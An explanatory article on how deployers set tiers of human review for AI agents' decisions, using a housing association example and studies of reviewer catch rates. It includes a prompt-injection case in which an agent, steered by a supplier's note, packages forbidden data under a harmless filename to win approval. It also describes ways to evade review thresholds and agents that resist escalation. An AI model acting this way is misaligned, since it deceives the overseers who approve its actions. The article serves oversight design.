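# Tiered human verification of AI agents' decisions: screened reviewers, multi-person agreement, professional sign-off and licensed seals

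## What it means for a person to verify an automated decision

Tiered human verification requires an AI agent to get a person's approval before it acts, with a stronger check when more is at stake. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying, filing, refusing or ordering, rather than only giving answers. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent to act on its behalf. A reviewer is anyone the deployer asks to check a decision the agent has proposed, whatever their qualifications. No official standard appears to set out levels of human check for agents, but existing practice in law, medicine, engineering and data work falls into a rough order of four tiers: one screened reviewer, agreement between several reviewers, sign-off by a registered professional, and a licensed professional's seal.

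A housing association, a non-profit landlord, might use an AI agent to handle tenants' accounts and repairs. The agent might propose to refund 40 dollars to a tenant who seems to have paid twice, refuse another tenant's hardship claim, file a court claim for rent arrears, and order the removal of an interior wall.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that the system around a model makes its output a decision rather than just text. When a model proposes a payment, for example, the surrounding software applies the deployer's rules to the proposal, and the bank then authorises or declines the payment. Zhu and Cai want designers to keep these steps separate, because a well-formed instruction can still breach a policy or a preference that the user never stated. An agent's decision is therefore a proposal that will change something in the world once the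 software lets it through, and a person should check it before that change happens.

Few deployers will have a person review every such proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human approval at set decision points, which deployers choose by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, reports a similar concern from Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne, who says the volume of work to audit can grow until nobody is truly accountable for it. Stewart was giving an opinion at a conference, but it is plausible that the volume could outgrow what people can audit.

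*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) favours directing scarce human attention to the moment before a consequential or hard-to-reverse change, to cases of high uncertainty, and to actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task. The tenants are in this last group, since none of them asked for an agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that sometimes the agent lacks the authority to act, or cannot tell what its user wants, and only a person can supply what is missing. The confusion starts because a deployer may therefore involve a person in a decision for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes.

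### Permission, verification and supervision

Human verification of automated decisions is usually called "human in the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines roles from several fields: in aviation, the person prevents harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on a refund may be filling any of these roles, and the deployer may not know which.

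It helps to distinguish verification from permission and supervision. Verification means someone checks that an act is right. Permission means someone with the authority to allow the act does so, and supervision means someone directs the work while it is under way.

The association's finance manager can permit the 40-dollar refund without opening the account, and may even permit one that the association does not owe, as a gesture. A clerk who compares the ledger with the bank statement and finds the same rent twice has verified the refund, even if the clerk has no power to pay it. A team leader who sets the agent's rules for matching payments, follows its progress through the accounts and corrects it halfway has supervised the agent. One person can permit, verify and supervise, but none of these replaces the others.

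Verification is the most demanding of these words. The US standards agency NIST, quoting the quality standard ISO 9000, defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. So someone must first write down what counts as a correct refund. The reviewer must then look at evidence, and the agent's own explanation is poor evidence. Zhu and Cai count a result as verifiable only if people can check it against something outside the model's own account.

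Permission is much easier to build. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a required approval a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. They contrast it with a switch, where the process runs by default and a person can veto or change the result. Payment software has a gate if it pays only when the manager approves, and a switch if it pays unless the manager objects within the hour. All four tiers are gates. But a gate only requires that the decision depend on the person's approval, so a manager who approves everything unread still satisfies it. Baum and Laux argue that such a manager is in the loop but oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect the tenants better. They reserve the word "oversight" for the switch, but their point about unread approvals doesn't depend on that definition. *Keeping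 an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly ties effective oversight to results. Oversight must make harm less frequent and less severe, and harms introduced by human intervention count too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives data on how often people approve an AI agent's actions without looking. The company has an interest in the results, since it is arguing for replacing most permission prompts in its programming agent with an automatic check. Users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions that each included one prompt showing a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

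The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and the result may understate what careful people do. The gap between prompts and plans comes from real use, but part of it must be taste, since people also reject plans they simply dislike. Even with those allowances, a count of approvals measures how often people gave permission, not how much they verified, and people in this experiment verified very little.

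Supervision has its clearest definition in engineering. The State of Oregon's *Seals and Signatures* defines "supervision and control" as establishing the nature of the work, directing and guiding its preparation, approving the product and accepting responsibility for it. The engineer must also spend time directly supervising the work. An engineer who first sees a drawing when it is finished has not supervised it, even if they have verified it.

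### The four tiers

| Who checks | What someone established about them beforehand | What they assert by approving | What they do not assert | What they stand to lose if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened check: one person, who need not hold a licence | Identity, and accuracy on known-answer items (cases whose correct answer the deployer already has) | That they looked at this case and it meets the instructions | Skill beyond the kind of case in the test; that a second person would agree | Usually the fee and further work |
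| Multi-person agreement: a set number of reviewers, judging separately | Ordinarily the same for each reviewer as in a screened check, plus an arrangement that keeps their answers apart | That enough of them reached the same answer separately | That the shared answer is right; that any one of them answers for it | What a single screened reviewer would lose, or less, since they share the blame |
| Registered professional sign-off: a named person on a professional register | Qualification, current registration, and a duty to follow the profession's code | That in their professional judgement the decision is proper | A measured accuracy on cases like this one | Their good standing and, in a serious case, their registration |
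| Licensed seal: a licence holder, using a mark that nobody else may use | A licence for that kind of work in that place | Legal responsibility for the work, often with a statement about its quality or how they prepared it | That the work is free of error; anything they have marked as outside their review | The licence, and possibly damages if the work causes harm |

The refund is an example of a screened check, and the refusal of the hardship claim is an example of multi-person agreement. The court claim shows sign-off by a registered professional, in this case a lawyer, and the removal of the wall shows a licensed seal, in this case a structural engineer's. Lawyers commonly hold licences too, but a seal differs from a sign-off because it is a reserved mark and its holder takes responsibility for the work by using it.

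The tiers in the table offer different mixtures of measured accuracy, independence, competence and legal accountability. A deployer who moves up a tier can gain one of these while losing another, so a higher tier does not necessarily catch more errors than the one below it.

A screened check supplies mostly measured accuracy, because the deployer has tested how often the reviewer gets this sort of case right. Multi-person agreement is supposed to add independence. For example, under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is legally deemed disproportionate. A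 recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Two reviewers with the same training, looking at the same screen, may well make the same mistake.

Sign-off by a registered professional usually doesn't involve measuring the reviewer's accuracy. The association doesn't test its lawyer on a hundred arrears claims with known answers before letting the lawyer approve one. It relies on the legal profession, which has examined the lawyer and can discipline them if needed.

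In New York, an engineer who seals a document takes professional responsibility for it. Under the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*, the seal and signature also indicate that, to the best of the engineer's knowledge and ability, the work is accurate and conforms to the applicable codes. The certificate in the rules of the Iowa Legislature (2021) is narrower. The engineer certifies that they are licensed and that they prepared the document or directly and personally supervised its preparation, but not that the work is correct. The Iowa Legislature's *542B.16 Seal* calls for the signature of the licensee in responsible charge, meaning the engineer who had direct control of the work. This makes accountability strong but independence weak, because the person who vouches for the drawing also made it or directed its making. New York does let an engineer seal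 work that others prepared, but only after a thorough written evaluation, which the engineer must keep for at least six years.

Suppose the association sends the 40-dollar refund to its structural engineer. The engineer has a licence to lose but may never have checked a refund against a rent ledger. A clerk who got 95 of 100 test refunds right would probably judge it better. Three such clerks would be the wrong reviewers for the wall, because they could all agree without any of them being able to tell whether it holds up the floor above.

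### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that a check gives to someone who relies on its result. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants who check other people's statements, distinguishes two levels of assurance. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers checks on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's report on its environmental performance or its compliance with a law.

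For reasonable assurance, the practitioner makes the risk of passing a materially wrong statement acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion on the statement. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether anything came to light to suggest the statement is materially wrong. An audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance and a review of them gives limited assurance, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

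The hardship case shows the difference. A reviewer might reach the limited conclusion that "nothing in the file suggests that this tenant qualifies for relief" by reading the agent's summary and asking the staff a question or two. To give the positive opinion that "this tenant does not qualify", the reviewer would need the bank statements, the benefit letters and probably a conversation with the tenant. IAASB similarly says that a practitioner who seeks limited assurance may examine fewer items, rely more on asking people questions, and obtain little or no evidence from outside the organisation.

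The same accountant can give either level of assurance, depending on the work they do, so choosing a tier does not by itself determine how much assurance the deployer gets. A lawyer who signs off on the court claim after skimming it for two minutes provides very little assurance, despite being a registered professional. The deployer has to specify both who checks and what they must examine.

The IAASB observes that the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion for the people relying on it, the more assurance they need for the check to be meaningful to them. But a higher level of assurance does not make up for vague criteria, because criteria that are unsuitable for limited assurance are also unsuitable for reasonable assurance. If the association's policy grants relief for "genuine hardship" without defining it, neither a single clerk nor a panel of five has a standard to verify the decision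 against.

Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB calls the level of assurance "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". A deployer whose agent proposes thousands of similar refunds is better placed to quantify it, because the deployer can count errors.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and residual error rate

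The IAASB divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts that fit an agent fairly well: the chance that the statement is wrong to begin with, the chance that the organisation's own controls miss the error, and the chance that the practitioner misses it too. For the refunds, these are the chances that the agent makes a mistake, that the automatic checks in the software around it miss the mistake, and that the reviewer does too.

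The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a check stops. The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that the check stops. The residual error rate is the share of approved decisions that are still wrong. When the agent proposes a refusal, as with the hardship claim, a catch stops an unjust refusal and a false alarm stops a justified one.

Some invented figures show how the residual error rate can rise while the clerk's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. Suppose that the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are wrong. The clerk stops 40 of the 50, a catch rate of 80%, and also stops 19 of the 950 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 2%. That leaves 941 approved refunds, of which 10 are wrong, so the residual error rate is about 1%. If the same clerk, with the same two rates, reviews a worse agent that gets 300 refunds in 1,000 wrong, 60 of the 746 approved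 refunds are wrong. The residual error rate is then about 8%, which leaves the tenants and the association worse off.

An approval rate measures none of this. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is a catch rate, because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous. The 97% from ordinary use is only an approval rate. If exactly 97% of the proposed actions were safe, a perfect reviewer and one who refused 3% at random would both produce it.

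## Choosing the level of human check from the stakes

A deployer can decide whether an AI agent's decision needs a human check, and how strong a check, by asking first whether the law reserves the decision to a person or a profession, then how bad a mistake would be, and then whether the check would cost less than the errors it prevents. For example, a clerk who catches 80% of wrong refunds may still cost more than the errors would have. The legal question comes first because if a statute requires a person to make the decision, the deployer must provide one, even when the person costs more than the errors.

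### Legal minimums

Some laws specify the reviewer's profession, such as the US state laws that reserve certain insurance denials for clinicians. Others specify how many people must check a decision, such as the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches. Often the law requires only that the reviewer be human.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A landlord in the EU whose AI agent refuses hardship claims should probably assume that the article applies, but it is very unlikely to cover a decision about a 40-dollar refund.

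An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks. This is closer to Baum and Laux's switch than to a gate, so a landlord could comply with Article 22 without operating any of the four tiers.

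A decision can still fall under the article when a person has the final say. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender drew strongly on. A deployer whose reviewers nearly always follow the agent's recommendation could be in a similar position.

A California law of September 2026 concerns employers who leave the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. A legal minimum makes sense for firing because the worker bears most of the loss from a mistake, while the employer would pay for the check. But a duty to involve a human does not specify what that person must know or examine. The deployer still has to choose a level of check at or above the minimum, based on what a mistake would do.

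### How bad a mistake would be

The damage an error does depends on how severe it is and on whether anyone notices it and can undo it. A tenant whom the association wrongly charges 40 dollars will probably complain, and the association can repay the money. A tenant who never learns that the association owes them 40 dollars won't complain. If a builder removes the wrong wall, everyone will notice, but it will be too late to undo the mistake.

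The stakes also depend on how many cases an error affects. An agent that misreads the hardship policy will make the same mistake on every claim, whereas misreading one bank statement harms one tenant. A reviewer who sees the claims one at a time may take the pattern for normal, so it is better for someone to check how the agent interprets the policy before it handles any claims.

The Singapore Consensus recommends that deployers choose where to require human approval based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Deployers may relax these requirements once an agent has proved reliable, an idea that also appears in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. Its companion report cites four triggers for approval from Singapore's digital regulator: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries set by the user. Neither list includes how easily an error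 can be detected, which seems an omission because an unnoticed error can go on for years.

Earned autonomy also needs a limit, because a good record is evidence that an agent rarely errs but does not reduce the damage from each error. For example, a record of ten thousand correct refunds does not justify letting an agent order the removal of a wall.

### Whether a check pays for itself

Where the loss is mostly money, the deployer can compare what a check saves with what it costs. A check is worth having when

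error rate × catch rate × loss > fee + expected cost of false alarms and delay

The error rate here is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong before anyone checks them. Suppose it is 3%, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong proposals, and each review costs 3 dollars. If a wrong decision loses 40 dollars, the check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.96 dollars, which is less than the fee. If the association would wrongly pay a contractor's invoice for 5,000 dollars, the check saves an average of 120 dollars, far more than the fee. At these rates, counting only the fee, the check is worth paying for when the possible loss is above 125 dollars.

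False alarms and delay raise that threshold. Suppose the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of correct proposals, each false alarm costs 25 dollars in staff time and phone calls, and the wait costs an average of 1 dollar per decision. Since 97% of the proposals are correct, false alarms cost 0.97 × 0.02 × 25, or about 49 cents per decision. The check now costs about 4.49 dollars per decision, and the loss has to exceed about 187 dollars for the check to save money.

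Delay can also make a check not worth doing, even when the decision is expensive. If a pipe has burst and the agent proposes a 5,000-dollar repair, an hour's wait for approval might add 200 dollars of water damage, while the check would still save only 120 dollars on average. The association would do better to let the agent call the plumber and have someone check the invoice before paying it.

A deployer can also use this comparison to choose between levels, by comparing each level with the next cheaper one. Suppose a panel of reviewers catches 90% of errors for 9 dollars and a single clerk catches 80% for 3 dollars. If a decision has a 3% chance of being wrong and an error would lose 1,000 dollars, the panel saves 27 dollars on average and the clerk saves 24 dollars. After fees, the panel leaves the deployer 18 dollars better off than no check would, and the clerk leaves it 21 dollars better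 off. The panel's extra 10 percentage points are worth the extra 6 dollars only when the loss exceeds 2,000 dollars.

The loss and the catch rate in the formula are easy to get wrong. The loss should be the amount that remains after any recovery, plus the cost of the recovery. If the association would recover 90% of a wrong 5,000-dollar payment, catching the error in advance saves little more than 500 dollars. The catch rate has to be based on the kind of case under review, not the reviewer's title.

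### Where the sum breaks down

The formula needs a loss in money, but people don't agree on a figure for a death, a prison term or the loss of a home, and the figure chosen largely determines the result. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposed court claims for rent arrears is wrong, and that a lawyer catches 80% of the wrong ones for 150 dollars a claim. If the association counts only its own wasted court costs, say 1,000 dollars for each wrong claim, the lawyer's check saves an average of 80 cents a claim, which is less than the fee. If it also assumes that every wrong claim makes a family lose its home, and counts that loss as 300,000 dollars in place of the court costs, the check saves an average of 240 dollars a claim, which is more than the fee.

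The lower figure is the correct amount for the association's own loss, but the family bears the rest. A deployer that counts only its own losses will therefore check too little whenever the harm falls on someone else.

The error rate is also hard to estimate for rare, grave mistakes. If the association checks 300 past claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, ten times the rate in the example. The association would need roughly 1,000 claims to tell the two rates apart with some confidence, since that many would contain about ten errors at the higher rate and one at the lower. It might not file 1,000 claims in a decade.

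People may also be owed a proper hearing however accurate the agent is. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines procedural fairness as a principle that requires more as the significance of a decision and its impact on someone's rights and interests increase. A tenant could reasonably object to losing a home when no person had considered the case, even if the agent was right.

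Governments put a price on death when they decide, for instance, whether a safer road junction is worth building, and refusing to use any number often means using a bad one without noticing. But those prices apply to small risks spread over many people, most of whom benefit from the road. They are much less convincing when a particular tenant could lose their home so that a landlord can save on legal fees.

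A fixed minimum level deals with this by allowing the formula only to raise the level of check above the minimum. The association could require a lawyer to approve every arrears claim, then use the formula to decide whether some claims need more than that. The drawback is that lawyers will read many claims that were already correct, and people who approve long runs of harmless proposals may look less closely, as Anthropic's testers did.

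### Canada's four levels

Canada's directive sets such minimums for the automated systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

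A department finds its system's level by answering the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover topics such as the algorithm, the data, the people affected, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result.

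The level determines what the department must do. The table lists the requirements for human involvement and approval in the directive's April 2023 text. The minimum number of experts also appears in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Human involvement in each decision | Peer review of the system | Who approves the system |
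|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | None required | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at set points, and a human makes the final decision | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
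| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | The same as at Level III | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the changes. On the current questionnaire page, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

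Peer review here means that experts examine the system before it launches, which differs from reviewers agreeing on a decision. The experts may come from a university, another public body or a contractor. They might find that the system treats a group of claimants unfairly, but they won't see that it has misread one claimant's bank statement. Only the official who makes the final decision can catch that, and the 2023 text requires the same human involvement at Level IV as at Level III. Level IV mainly makes the approval of the system stricter. A department that wants two officials to agree on each irreversible decision has to add that rule itself.

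The scoring also has a weakness. It adds up points from different areas, so low scores in some can offset a very high score in another. The questions on impact carry at most 52 of the 169 points, and the single question on the type of decision carries 8. A system with the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would score 36% and land at Level II, which allows decisions without human involvement. A real system like this would surely also score points on its data and algorithm, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. Letting one very severe impact trigger the higher level would avoid this problem.

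### Graduated oversight of agent-written code

In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes a scheme for setting the level of human oversight for AI agents that write software in regulated fields such as banking. Kang classifies each coding task by whether it affects a function that a regulator wants people to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the bank could reverse it without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is.

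If the code affects a regulated function such as credit approval, the agent must stop and have a person review its proposed approach before it writes anything. A person also authorises the finished code before release. These checks apply whatever the code's other scores, so a change to the threshold for granting loans always gets them. If the code affects customers directly, or affects them indirectly and involves personal data or an irreversible change, the agent may write and test it alone, but a person approves the release. Internal, low-risk code, such as a new field in an internal log, goes through automatically and is monitored afterwards.

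A bank that copied Kang's published rules as written would give some of its riskier code a weaker check, although Kang claims that raising any of the risks never weakens the oversight. The problem is that the rules run in order and stop at the first match. For example, internal code one link away from the credit-approval system gets the strictest level under a late rule. If the same code also faces customers, an earlier rule matches first and assigns only the middle level. The same ordering lets some customer-facing tasks skip the safeguard that sends uncertain classifications to the strictest level. Moving the tests for links and uncertainty ahead of the customer rule would fix both problems.

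Kang also sets conditions for relaxing oversight. A type of task may move down a tier after at least 20 consecutive clean releases with no anomalies, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% and the compliance team agrees. It moves up immediately after an anomaly, a security incident or a change in regulation. Tightening oversight faster than relaxing it is sensible, but 20 releases are a small sample. An agent whose releases fail 5% of the time would still have about a 36% chance of producing 20 clean ones in a row.

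The scheme has no field results yet. Kang illustrates it with a fictional bank, and the estimate that it keeps 84–97% of the speed of agentic coding comes from a model rather than a measurement.

### Escalating when the agent is unsure

An alternative rule has the agent ask for human review whenever its confidence is low. This is appealing because nobody has to score decisions in advance, and reviewers can focus on the hard cases.

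The agent's confidence, if accurate, is an estimate of the error rate for the case at hand, but the error rate is only one term in the formula. For a 5,000-dollar payment, an 80% catch rate and a 3-dollar fee, a check is worth its fee once the chance of error passes 0.075%. An agent that asks for help only when it is less than 95% sure will pay a 5,000-dollar invoice with a 4% chance of error without asking anyone, although a 3-dollar check would have saved 160 dollars on average. The rule also fails when the agent is confidently wrong, which is when a check is most needed.

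Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, provide some evidence on how the two rules give different results. They built a system with three tiers of AI agents that play medical roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case as low, medium, high or critical, gives a confidence score, explains its reasoning, and may flag the case for the tier above. Agents in the higher tier can accept or reject flagged cases, and they accepted 85% of those from the lowest tier and 70% of those from the middle tier.

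The system can also ask for a human clinician. Kim and colleagues found that the agents' median confidence was higher in the cases where it did so than in the others. Confidence scores above about 0.90 were mostly in cases the agents had rated as high or critical risk. A rule that called a doctor only when confidence was low would have missed many of the cases the system rated most dangerous.

The pattern, which Kim and colleagues call counterintuitive, is less surprising given how they define confidence. Their score measures how sure an agent is of its risk rating, and an agent can be very sure that a case is critical without being sure what to do about it. The finding also does not establish that the agents were wrong in the cases they sent to a person. It is good evidence that risk and doubt are different signals, but weaker evidence that following the risk signal prevents more errors.

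In their small trial with clinicians, the system got 8 of 20 medical triage cases right by itself and 12 right with doctors' feedback, which made none of its correct answers wrong. The six doctors averaged 51.8% working alone. The results are encouraging for combining the system with doctors, but a difference of four cases could easily shrink in a larger trial.

A deployer can still use the agent's uncertainty to raise the level of human check above the one set by the stakes, but should never use the agent's confidence to lower it. Risk scores can also direct human effort, as in a Swedish mammography trial where an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan.

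### How these schemes fail

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. If the association checks only payments above 187 dollars, a 5,000-dollar job split into 50 orders of 100 dollars each can go through without review. This can happen without anyone intending it, because agents ordinarily break a large task into steps, and each step may look trivial. The association can add up an agent's orders by supplier, property and tenant over, say, three months, and choose the level of check from the total. Someone who knows the period can still spread orders over a longer time, so the association should also check a few small orders at random.

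A decision can also be split across stages, and each part then looks like mere assistance. For example, one agent might summarise a tenant's bank statements, another might score the hardship, and a member of staff might then sign the refusal. Canada's guide addresses this by covering any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process. Kang's test for links between pieces of code has a similar purpose.

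Self-scoring is harder to fix. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and a higher level brings more work and more senior approvals. The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a team that has learned little about its system may get a lower level than one that has investigated it thoroughly. Kang's principle is better on this point because uncertainty about a task is supposed to raise the level.

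The mitigation questions can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 92 risk points (54% of the maximum) is at Level III, but the deduction brings it down to 78.2 points (46%), which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, that would remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. Yet a wrong refusal is just as serious for the person who receives it, even though good data practices and audit trails may well make such errors rarer.

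There are some safeguards against generous scoring. Departments must publish their results and may have to produce documents to support their answers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that peer reviewers examine the questionnaire along with the system. A private deployer has none of these safeguards unless it sets them up. At the least, someone who gains nothing from a low score should do the scoring.

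The agent shouldn't choose the level of check either. When Kim and colleagues added agents instructed to favour low-risk ratings and resist escalation, the system's safety scores fell as the share of such agents grew. They also found that removing the lowest tier of agents, which sees every case first, did more damage than removing either of the others. The tests used AI agents and benchmark questions, but the same concern applies to human checks, because a case wrongly marked as minor at the first sorting step never reaches the lawyer or the engineer.

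Small harms can add up to a bad outcome even when the formula is right about each case. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 refunds a year and gets 3% of them wrong, at a cost of 40 dollars each. Those 600 errors cost 24,000 dollars. Checking every refund would cost 60,000 dollars and save only 19,200, so the association is right not to do it. But it could pay 600 dollars for a clerk to examine 200 refunds and find about five of the errors. If those have a common cause and fixing it prevents half of the year's errors, the association saves up to 12,000 dollars. The Government of Canada similarly suggests that departments might review their assessments more often when a system handles high volumes or affects many people.

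The yearly total also doesn't show which tenants bear the errors. If the agent misreads payments that arrive weekly, the same tenants will lose 40 dollars repeatedly, and after a year a household could be 480 dollars short, which might be enough for the agent to propose an arrears claim against it. The association should keep a running total for each tenant as well as for each type of decision, and have a person check the account before the small errors lead to a mistaken claim.

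## Preparing the decision so that a reviewer can find the error

After choosing a level of check, a deployer must still decide what to show the reviewer. If the housing association asks only "Refuse hardship claim 2207?", neither a clerk nor a lawyer can tell whether the refusal is wrong. At every tier, the reviewer needs to know exactly what the agent will do, what evidence supports it, what remains uncertain and what happens if the decision is wrong. The reviewer must also be able to reject the action before it takes effect.

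### How often people miss an agent's errors

People who review an agent's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. They can also develop approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the commands, while an automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers would have added little to that check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, a lower rate than on the rest. They might have done better if a filter had spared them the routine prompts.

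*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55% of the unsafe requests.

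The catch rates were therefore about 14%, 60% and 45%. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session, whereas more than a third of Yan's actions and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were bad. People may well check more carefully when they keep finding errors, although the tasks and participants differed too much to be sure. If they do, they will review more reliable agents less carefully.

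*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, conducted by Vaccaro and colleagues. People working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. An average over so many tasks can't predict how one clerk will do with one agent. But the association can't assume that adding a clerk to an accurate agent will make its decisions more accurate, because the clerk may stop correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

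### What the request should contain

The request should state what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agent incidents and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The housing equivalent would be asking a reviewer to approve "set claim 2207 to status R" without explaining that status R sends the tenant a refusal letter and restarts arrears collection.

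Even a full description of an action can fail to reveal a problem that arose in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing malicious instructions, copies the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

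Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each version went to 20 people, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
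| The user's original restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as in the row above, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the reviewer a statement, linked to the log entries, that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows. It included no judgment on whether this broke the restriction.

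Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues also didn't register their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two versions, so one summary sentence may be too little for a long chain of events.

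Fuller requests also made people refuse more legitimate actions. Between the first row and the last, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% and the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. If an agent gets 3% of its proposals wrong, then at those rates the fullest request would catch about 9 more errors per 1,000 proposals and cause about 57 more false alarms. It would be worth using only if a missed error cost more than about six times as much as a false alarm, even before counting the reviewer's time. An unjust refusal of hardship relief easily meets that condition, but a wrong 40-dollar refund does not if a false alarm costs 25 dollars. These rates come from a study in which half the requests were unsafe, so an association with a good agent would need to measure its own rates.

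Li and colleagues prove a simple version of Zhu and Cai's point that the evidence has to come from outside the agent's own account. If two cases leave identical records, but the agent is right in one and wrong in the other, nobody who reads only the record can tell them apart. Their example is a reference in a bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. The sentence "the tenant's income averages 2,050 dollars a month" also looks the same whether or not the agent has read the bank statements correctly, so the reviewer needs the statements themselves. Having a second AI model check the agent's summary won't help if that model sees nothing else.

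A request for review should identify any missing evidence. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to track an agent's steps returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, rather than treating the gap as a sign of safety. If the association has no bank statement for February, the request should list it as missing, because a reviewer who sees statements for the other two months may not notice that the policy requires three.

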